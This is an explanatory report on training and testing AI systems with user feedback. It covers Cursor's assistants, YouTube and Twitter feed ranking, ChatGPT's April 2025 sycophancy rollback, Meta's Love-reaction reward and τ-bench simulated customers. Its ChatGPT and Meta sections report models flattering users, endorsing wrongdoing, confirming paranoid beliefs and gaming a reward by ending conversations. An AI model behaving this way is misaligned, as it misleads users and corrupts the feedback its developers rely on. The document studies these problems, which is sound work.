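Code can contain a security hole even if a programmer accepts it, keeps it for a month and never complains. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of an edit. Keep Rate covers a longer period, though Heule and Katz don't say how long. Like all revealed preferences, it is ambiguous, because people delete good code when their plans change and keep bad code they haven't read closely. Someone who moves on to the next feature may be satisfied or may have missed a fault.

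Suppose version A writes 100 edits. Users keep 80, and 4 of those prove faulty weeks later. Version B writes code that looks clearer but has faults that are harder to spot. Users keep 82 of its 100 edits, and 8 of those prove faulty. B has the higher Keep Rate, but A leaves users with 76 sound edits and B with 74. If the live loop rewards only early responses, it will favour B. Colleagues who never used the assistant may also have to repair the code, and nobody will have recorded their opinion.

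Cursor's results for Tab and Composer are reasonable evidence that live feedback changed what users accepted and kept. But Cursor sells both products, and neither account covers faults that users discovered later. Finding out whether users ended up with better software would take a longer test, preferably run by outsiders. Cursor already has a tool that traces finished code back to the request that produced it, so researchers could randomly assign versions, wait a few months and count how many later repairs traced back to each version.

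Such results would be hard to use in the live loop. A loop that produces a new version every five hours could produce about 100 in three weeks, so a fault found three weeks after an edit would be evidence about a policy that Cursor had already replaced. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks and return to the user less often, which would produce fewer user responses but let users judge a finished result. That might catch more faults before anyone accepts the code, but it would also slow the supply of on-policy data, and getting that data is the main reason for running the loop so fast.

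## Social media feeds: recorded clicks as evidence of what people want

The program that ranks a social media feed is also an agent. Its state is what the platform knows about a user, its actions are the posts or videos it shows, and its feedback is the user's recorded behaviour. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Ranking by such predictions treats engagement as a revealed preference, that is, as evidence that people want more of whatever they respond to.

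Cursor trains on fresh responses to each new version of its assistants. A large video or social media platform also retrains often, but much of its data comes from older versions of its recommender and from other recommenders. The platform's log contains no responses to items it never showed, and the responses it does contain may not reflect what users want. Statistical corrections help with the gaps, but reweighting clicks can't show whether people are glad they clicked.

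### Estimating a policy that never ran

Suppose an old policy chose between two videos at random, regardless of who was watching. It showed A 900 times and got 90 clicks, and it showed B 100 times and got 20 clicks. A developer wants to know how often people would click if a new policy always showed B.

Inverse propensity weighting estimates this from the log. The propensity is the probability with which the old policy showed an item, here 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Each recorded response r is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. It gets a weight equal to the new policy's probability of showing that item, π, divided by the old policy's probability, β. The estimate is the average over all n showings:

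estimated click rate = (1/n) Σ (π/β) × r.

If the new policy always shows B, each click on A has a weight of 0/0.9 = 0 and each click on B has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The 20 clicks on B count as 200, so the estimated click rate is 200/1,000 = 20%. For a policy that shows each video half the time, the weights are about 0.56 and 5, so the estimate is (50 + 100)/1,000 = 15%.

The figure for B comes from only 100 showings, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points, compared with 1 point for A. Estimates for rarer videos are erratic. If only one of the 1,000 showings had been of a third video, C, that showing would have a weight of 1,000, and the estimate for always showing C would be 100% if the person clicked and 0% if they scrolled past. For a video that the old policy never showed, calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, so the log can't be used to make an estimate.

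The developer also needs to know how the old policy chose what to show. If it showed B mainly to cyclists, the 20% mainly describes cyclists. The weights must use the probability of showing B to each kind of user, and the developer still can't tell from the log how B would do with kinds of users who never saw it.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how YouTube used such weights to train a recommender that chose among millions of videos. YouTube multiplied each term of the policy gradient, the method Tab also uses, by the weight of the recorded action. Without this correction, training settles on showing each item with a probability proportional to its average reward times the old policy's probability of showing it. In the example, that product is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for A and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for B, so the new policy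 would show A 82% of the time, even though people are twice as likely to click on B when they see it. With the correction, it would learn to show B.

Several programs chose YouTube's recommendations, so the team couldn't record the old probabilities directly and instead trained a network to estimate them from the log. It also capped the weights at about 20 to keep a chance click on a rarely shown video from dominating the training. The cap introduces bias, but watch time fell by 0.52% when the team raised it to about 148.

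To collect responses to videos that the usual policy rarely showed, the team gave 5% of users a policy that sampled its recommendations instead of always choosing the most probable ones, and trained that policy partly on their responses. Viewing time in this group rose by 0.07%. The team ruled out choosing at random from the whole catalogue because that would probably have produced inappropriate recommendations. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that went further, in which an Indian platform replaced personalised posts with randomly picked ones for 2 million users. But developers still often have to work from old records. For example, the recommender in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) learns only from data that an earlier policy collected.

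When YouTube tested the correction on live users, the share of recommendations from outside the most-recommended videos nearly tripled. People watched 0.53% more videos, but their total viewing time didn't change significantly. Chen and colleagues took the extra views as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. A later change adapted the correction to pages with several recommendations. It raised viewing time by 0.85% but reduced the number of videos watched by 0.16%. This would be a slight decline in enjoyment if measured by videos watched, but an improvement if measured by viewing time, on which the earlier change had no significant effect. The paper reports no user ratings that could show which measure better reflects enjoyment.

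### An impulsive and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, doubt that measures such as clicks are a safe guide to what people want. They imagine a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach.

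Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as an impulsive self and a reflective self, who scroll through a feed together. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item while still interested, and after each item stays interested with probability q. For each item viewed, the user gives up W, the value of spending that time on something else. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. When an item does appeal to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one even if the reflective self wants to stop.

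A session therefore continues for 1/(1 − q) items on average while the reflective self is interested, and then for another p/(1 − p) items until the impulsive self lets go. The extra items cost W each and bring the reflective self nothing:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1:

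| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More interesting | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Even more moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

In an A/B test that measured only session length, the interesting feed and the moreish feed would look like equally good improvements on the original, but the interesting feed raises the user's benefit by 1 and the moreish feed lowers it by 2. If the company keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions lengthen to 7.5 items, and the user then gains nothing from them. Any further increase makes the user quit abruptly ("cold turkey") after a long period in which engagement only rose.

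The company in this model wants its users to benefit. It fails because it can observe how long they stay but not how much they benefit, so removing the profit motive wouldn't be enough to fix the problem. Content that tempts people to keep watching isn't always bad. If the more tempting videos are also better, session length and benefit can rise together up to a point, which the company has to find.

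The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Many people would agree about a third hour of videos, but this is a value judgement that can't be confirmed from logs. The model also assumes that people correctly predict what a visit will be worth. Someone who always expects to stay for five minutes could keep opening the app even though the visits leave them worse off, and the company would never see them suddenly quit, which would have warned it of the problem.

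### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement and stated preferences differ on a real platform. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This chronological feed was the baseline, so that angry tweets from accounts the user had chosen to follow wouldn't be attributed to the algorithm.

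The participants then judged all the tweets in random order. They described the emotions in each tweet and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also answered questions about partisanship and hostility. The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

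| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

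Users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, but they wanted its political tweets less. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Engagement was therefore a slightly useful guide to which tweets users wanted in general, but a misleading one for political tweets, as the model would predict if political anger is moreish.

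In an exploratory analysis, the researchers built a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then took the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed.

Most of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The new feed also left readers feeling no better about either side than the algorithm's feed did. Asking people what they want can therefore give them a calmer feed that shows them more of what they already believe. Milli and colleagues partly remedied this by breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of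 the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

Nobody used the re-ranked feed, and a platform would have far more than twenty tweets to choose from, possibly including civil ones from the other side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and they gave each tweet more attention than someone scrolling would. The audit is good evidence that the algorithm's selections differed from what people said they wanted, but it can't show how using a different feed for months would affect people.

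### Changing people's real feeds

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 users of X (formerly Twitter) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on wellbeing. Wellbeing was measured with a general question about life satisfaction, which may be too blunt to detect a feed's effect over seven weeks.

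The switch also moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off for people who were already using it had no comparable effect, probably because it had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they continued to follow afterwards. Milli and colleagues had treated the choice of whom to follow as deliberate, though they acknowledged that past recommendations shape it. A platform's log therefore records behaviour that the ranker helped to produce. This problem is more severe with simulated gullible users, as discussed later.

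In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five alternative rankers on 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A browser extension rearranged, replaced or added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some rankers favoured posts that showed compassion or curiosity, for example, and another inserted news from reliable sources. The researchers measured political hostility by asking people how warmly they felt towards each party on a 100-point scale. On average, the rankers narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 points. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a shorter experiment on X that changed how much hostile political content people saw. Stray and colleagues put its effect at 2.1 points.

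The new rankers reduced daily use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by about 19 seconds on X. The increase implies that X's own ranking was not the best possible for keeping people on the site. The result suggests that platforms have some room to pursue other goals without losing engagement, at least on desktop computers, the only devices the extension could reach.

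Users of the new rankers reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Two of the rankers significantly reduced political hostility. One of them, the news ranker, also had the largest negative effect on reported experience. A company that trained its ranker on users' satisfaction would probably have removed the news again. The other promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and it caused no significant drop in satisfaction, so reducing hostility doesn't always conflict with satisfying users.

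### The case for behaviour, and what surveys miss

Behavioural data are still useful. People produce them in enormous quantities just by using the platform. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the extension recorded 84 million actions such as likes and shares, while the final survey received 3,739 responses. Behaviour also reveals tastes that people can't describe or would rather not admit to. The study of writing assistance in the first section found that people can be wrong about what drives their own choices.

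People who answer surveys may also describe the tastes they would like to have. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this bias by asking 20 young adults to design a news feed for an invented person. The participants chose more reliable sources than an engagement-based feed did and found the result more satisfying. But people may choose more serious news for someone else than they would want themselves. The study also excluded people whose behaviour matched what they said they wanted, so it can't show how common the mismatch is.

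A platform can't ask users about every item, and Kim and colleagues point out that answers about a few items are hard to generalise to the rest. Even complete answers would miss some things. Someone might truthfully say they want to see each of 40 videos and still regret the length of the session. A person's answers also leave out effects on other people, such as the political opponents whose tweets disappeared from the re-ranked Twitter feeds. Explicit approval can mislead developers in other ways, as ChatGPT's April 2025 update showed.

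Longer conversations may reveal more about what people want than ratings do. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who were interviewed about their preferences preferred the resulting feed to a baseline 48% of the time and preferred the baseline 29% of the time. People who filled in a structured form instead were almost evenly split between their new feed, the baseline and no preference.

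Preferences also change, and people rarely update their settings. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts people to reflect while they scroll. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, for example, it may suggest adding video games to a list of things to avoid. The extension inserts and removes videos itself and simulates viewing that matches the person's stated wishes, so YouTube's algorithm learns from engagement that no human produced.

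In a ten-day study with 15 people, those who used Compass revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to take the initiative themselves. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49% of the Compass feeds and 59% of viewing time, compared with 20% and 21% for the other feeds. The study is too small to give precise figures, but it suggests that people will spend their time on what they say they want if the feed offers more of it. A log from their old feeds would have contained little evidence of this, because those feeds seldom offered them such videos.

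## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: training on users' approval

A thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer is an explicit statement of approval, unlike a click on a video, which people sometimes make against their better judgement. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, one of the language models behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on such ratings. It flattered and agreed with people so readily that OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. A model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them, is called sycophancy.

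Some of the flattery was merely silly. Futurism quotes a user whom ChatGPT had told "you just said something deep as hell without flinching". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes worse effects, including answers that fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

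### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI usually develops many small changes separately, tests them and then combines them into one update. It first trains the model to imitate good answers, then applies reinforcement learning with several rewards at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it. The weight of each reward affects how the finished model behaves.

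The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the increase in sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

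The thumbs reward is therefore one suspected cause among several. OpenAI doesn't report an experiment that would separate their effects, such as training the same update without that reward. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blames too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, so users' approval may already have influenced its models before April.

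Before the release, OpenAI ran automatic tests on stored prompts, safety tests, hands-on trials by its own experts and an A/B test with a small number of users. The automatic test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure what people say they like at the time, through thumbs ratings and choices between two answers, and how they use ChatGPT. They don't measure whether people later endorsed the advice or benefited from it. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably also earn more of them in a test, much as Cursor's A/B test measured roughly what its training rewarded.

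Some of the experts said the model "felt" slightly off. Others worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk but had no release test for it. The company had to weigh these impressions against good numbers. It released the model because users in the test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Users' ratings had probably helped to cause it. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

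### When adding a reward reverses the choice

Suppose someone has sold three homemade candles to friends and asks ChatGPT whether to quit their job tomorrow and make candles full time. A frank answer suggests trying a few markets first. A flattering answer calls the plan brave and brilliant. A third answer misreads the question and explains how to melt wax. The primary reward measures the quality of the advice, and the approval reward is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. If approval has the weight w,

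total reward = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × approval reward.

| Answer | Primary reward | Approval reward | Total at w = 0.15 | Total at w = 0.30 | Total at w = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.755 | 0.71 | 0.665 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Misreads the question | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each reward looks sensible by itself. The primary reward ranks the frank answer first, and the approval reward correctly ranks the useless one last. But when the two are combined, the frank answer leads the flattering one by 0.3 − 0.7w, where w is the approval reward's weight, so the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds about 43%.

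Suppose three teams each propose a change that moves 15% of the weight to approval. Any one of these changes leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.195, and any two leave it ahead by 0.09, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.015. Reinforcement learning then makes the flattering answer more probable, although a penalty for moving away from the starting policy would limit the effect of such a small lead. The flattering answer also comes out ahead if the teams keep the primary reward's weight at 1 and add approval with any weight above 0.75.

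OpenAI's statements give no weights, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the April update failed in exactly this way. But the example shows why testing each change separately may not reveal their combined effect.

### Meta's model of the Love reaction

OpenAI doesn't describe how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained on users' reactions to its chatbot, Meta AI.

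OpenAI wanted to use users' reactions because paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines, which may not reflect what users care about. If someone asks for a joke for a friend's birthday card, an annotator can check that it is inoffensive and makes sense, but only the user can judge whether the friend would laugh.

Meta AI's users can react to a message with a heart (a "Love reaction"), and about one message in 1,000 receives one. The team chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using the chatbot. A person's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher if the share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher. The same difference in thumbs-up ratings went with 5% higher odds. But continued use is a form of engagement, so it has the same weakness as time spent on a social media feed.

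Han and colleagues trained the reward model on a million messages to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. They checked it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had trained directly to earn hearts. The reward model's average prediction for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests.

The team then trained three new versions, each with a helpfulness reward of weight 0.7 and a safety reward of weight 0.3, both based on annotators' judgements. The Love reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the rewards competed for influence over the same model without scoring the same answers. In a live test, users sent each version at least a million prompts. The table also includes results from automatic tests:

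| Measure | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise in Love reactions is relative. They went from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%, or 28 more for every 100,000 messages. The smaller rise could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. The loss of helpfulness is modest but affects far more answers. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the version without the Love reward about 56% of the time. The test can't show whether users who didn't react were happier too, though the extra Love reactions may indicate that many were.

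The "bye" figures come from the model gaming the reward. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, and the model learned to end conversations itself. It answered one user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting, and it said goodbye several times in a row to someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, whereas Cursor's Composer had learned to ask too many.

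The researchers saw repeated goodbyes only at the higher weight, though "bye" had already become nearly three times as common at the lower one. They suggest counting the Love reward only for answers that score well on helpfulness. In the candle example, a minimum primary reward of 0.7 would rule out the flattering answer however many people liked it, but this method works only if the primary reward gives flattering answers low scores.

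Hearts mostly reflected mood. Training on them made the model more cheerful and increased its use of exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The network that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom give hearts to refusals.

### Does approval track benefit?

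A cheerful tone may be harmless, but advice that people like can leave them worse off. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about personal conflicts.

They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a person had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum's community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In one case that The Decoder describes, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable.

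This GPT-4o was a version from November 2024, according to Cheng and colleagues' preprint of the same title (2025). Sycophancy was therefore a problem before the April update, and reverting to an older version was unlikely to remove it.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions either as justified or as unjustified. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version, compared with the critical one, on seven-point scales:

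| Outcome | First imagined study | Second imagined study | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of these after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. In the second study, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. People rated the reply more highly if they believed this, but flattery affected their judgement about as much either way.

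These experiments had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of each difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement. In the third experiment, the critical assistant condemned everyone, and no outsider had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined disputes avoid that problem, but participants had nothing at stake in them. The study also measured intentions straight after the exchange, before anyone could have repaired or lost a relationship.

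The evidence about ratings is stronger. In all three experiments, people gave higher ratings to the assistant that made them less willing to make amends, so a reward based on those ratings would have favoured it. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. The results fit this explanation, since people in a quarrel liked hearing that they were right, while strangers on Reddit often disagreed. This also supports using paid raters, who have no stake in the quarrel.

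### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Anthropic employed two of the four researchers. They call a conversation potentially disempowering if it could leave someone with false beliefs, or if the person hands over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the assistant. In one common pattern, people asked Claude for the exact words to send to a romantic partner.

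Claude models rated how serious this potential was in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. On a test set, their ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

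The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. Where there were signs that the harm had actually happened, the share was still above average if users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average if they appeared to have acted against their own values or made a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs.

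This is likely because people in the second group often knew something had gone wrong. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". People who had come to believe in a conspiracy mostly kept believing in it, so they had no reason to complain. Ratings may therefore track benefit fairly well when people notice the harm before rating the conversation, but poorly when the harm appears later or goes unnoticed.

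Sharma and colleagues had no data on how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask an assistant for moral verdicts may simply rate generously. But the pattern held across different subjects, so it doesn't just reflect a few topics that attract both high ratings and risky advice.

The team also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts intended to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting from more answers made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. Unlike users, who apparently preferred such replies, the reward model neither favoured nor discouraged them. A primary reward that already favours honesty may therefore need explicit training against disempowering replies, although the prompts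 were artificial and the model that classified the answers was sometimes inconsistent.

### Changes since the rollback

OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first statement, it had said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Later in 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. None of these statements gives rates of sycophancy before and after the changes, so they don't show how well the changes worked.

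The two studies published in 2026 offer only partial evidence about newer models. Cheng and colleagues tested models available by August 2025. Sharma and colleagues sampled more recent conversations, from December 2025, about 60% of which used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude risked giving people false beliefs. For example, it told some people who thought others were secretly following them that the evidence was "CONFIRMED". So another company's models still had the problem more than seven months after OpenAI's rollback, though in a small share of conversations.

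Companies may also have commercial reasons to tolerate flattery. Semafor reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz believes OpenAI was optimising for engagement, and Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to remove a trait that brings people back. OpenAI withdrew the April version quickly, which suggests that obvious flattery can also harm a company. Milder flattery, which users may mistake for objective advice, is less likely to cause a backlash.

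Ratings still contain information that is hard to get in other ways. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The person who asked the question also knows best what they were trying to do. Paid raters can miss that, and they may share the blind spots of whoever wrote their guidelines. But users are worse at judging an answer that flatters them, especially before they have acted on it. Developers could use ratings to choose an answer's tone or format and use other checks for its accuracy and advice, but those checks would have to detect problems that users miss.

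Asking people to rate a response again later would help in some cases. Someone who quit their job to sell candles could give a much better-informed rating after three months than immediately after the conversation. It would help less with someone who still believes a conspiracy theory that the assistant agreed with, because their later rating may be just as favourable as the first.

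## Simulated customers in τ-bench: testing agents without people

OpenAI's A/B test of the April update involved real users, but companies that build customer service agents often want to test an agent before any customer uses it, and again after every change. One solution is to have a language model play the customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of this kind. The Greek letter tau in its name stands for "tool-agent-user".

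Two later studies replaced the simulated customers with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people for all 165 of the benchmark's tasks and concluded that simulated customers are generally too easy to serve. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in four countries for 18 of the tasks and found that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look harder than they are.

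### A task and its pass mark

The agent works for an online shop in 115 of the tasks and for an airline in the other 50. It has the company's rules, a database of invented customers and orders, and tools that read or change the database. The simulated customer has a written instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is also full-size and backlit, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

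When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the final state the task's author expected. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer asked for, such as the size of a refund. The reward is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

This pass mark shows whether the agent reached the result that an author specified for an invented customer. It does not directly measure any of the four senses of "preference", and nobody is asked whether the service was good.

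The same agent may pass a task once and fail it another time, so Yao and colleagues also report pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all of k attempts. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would succeed in all four attempts only 41% of the time. Repeating tasks this way with people would be slow. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, so running all 165 tasks once would take about 26 hours, and running them four times would take more than 100.

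The original τ-bench uses its simulator only to write the customer's messages. Other developers also have the simulator judge the service, so Zhou and colleagues tested both roles, using a survey to test the judging.

### How people differ from simulated customers

Zhou and colleagues' participants, all in the United States, played the customers in τ-bench's instructions and talked to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The team collected three conversations per task. It then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The table compares people with one of those models, GPT-4o:

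| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a polite expression, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to a different approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

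To turn such differences into scores, Zhou and colleagues compare the simulator's figure M with the human figure H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

The score is 100 when the two figures are equal. GPT-4o scores about 48 out of 100 for politeness (2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3)) and about 7 for short messages.

The team's overall index is the average of six scores. Four cover behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives and when, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The fifth measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's, and the sixth measures how well it predicts the agent's success. When the team compared people with other people, the index was 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

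Better language models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Four models specially trained to imitate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

The agent passed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, passing up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which simulated customers volunteer what the agent needs and put up with its mistakes. The agent did worse with the specially trained simulators than with people, but the team attributes this to the simulators' difficulty in following the instructions.

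Some of the gap may come from participants' own mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. A good agent has to cope with some mistakes, because real customers also forget things and misread messages. But a participant who misreads the instruction might ask for the wrong keyboard and receive it, and the agent would fail the task even though a real customer who made the same request would have got what they wanted.

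### Who decides whether the service was good?

After each conversation, participants in Zhou and colleagues' study rated the service and said whether the agent had completed the task. These are stated preferences, given immediately by people with nothing at stake. The team then gave the same conversations and survey to LLM judges.

One of these judges, GPT-5.1, rated the experience much higher than people did. Its scores were 1.11 points higher on a three-level scale of how human the agent seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-level scale about using the agent again. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did. The gap in how human the agent seemed might have been smaller with an ordinary chat window, because the participants' screens showed some of the agent's intermediate steps, which some participants said made it seem wordy.

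Participants often disagreed with the automatic pass-or-fail grades. They judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were therefore about as likely to report success after a fail as after a pass. They also rated efficiency and other qualities almost the same in the two groups.

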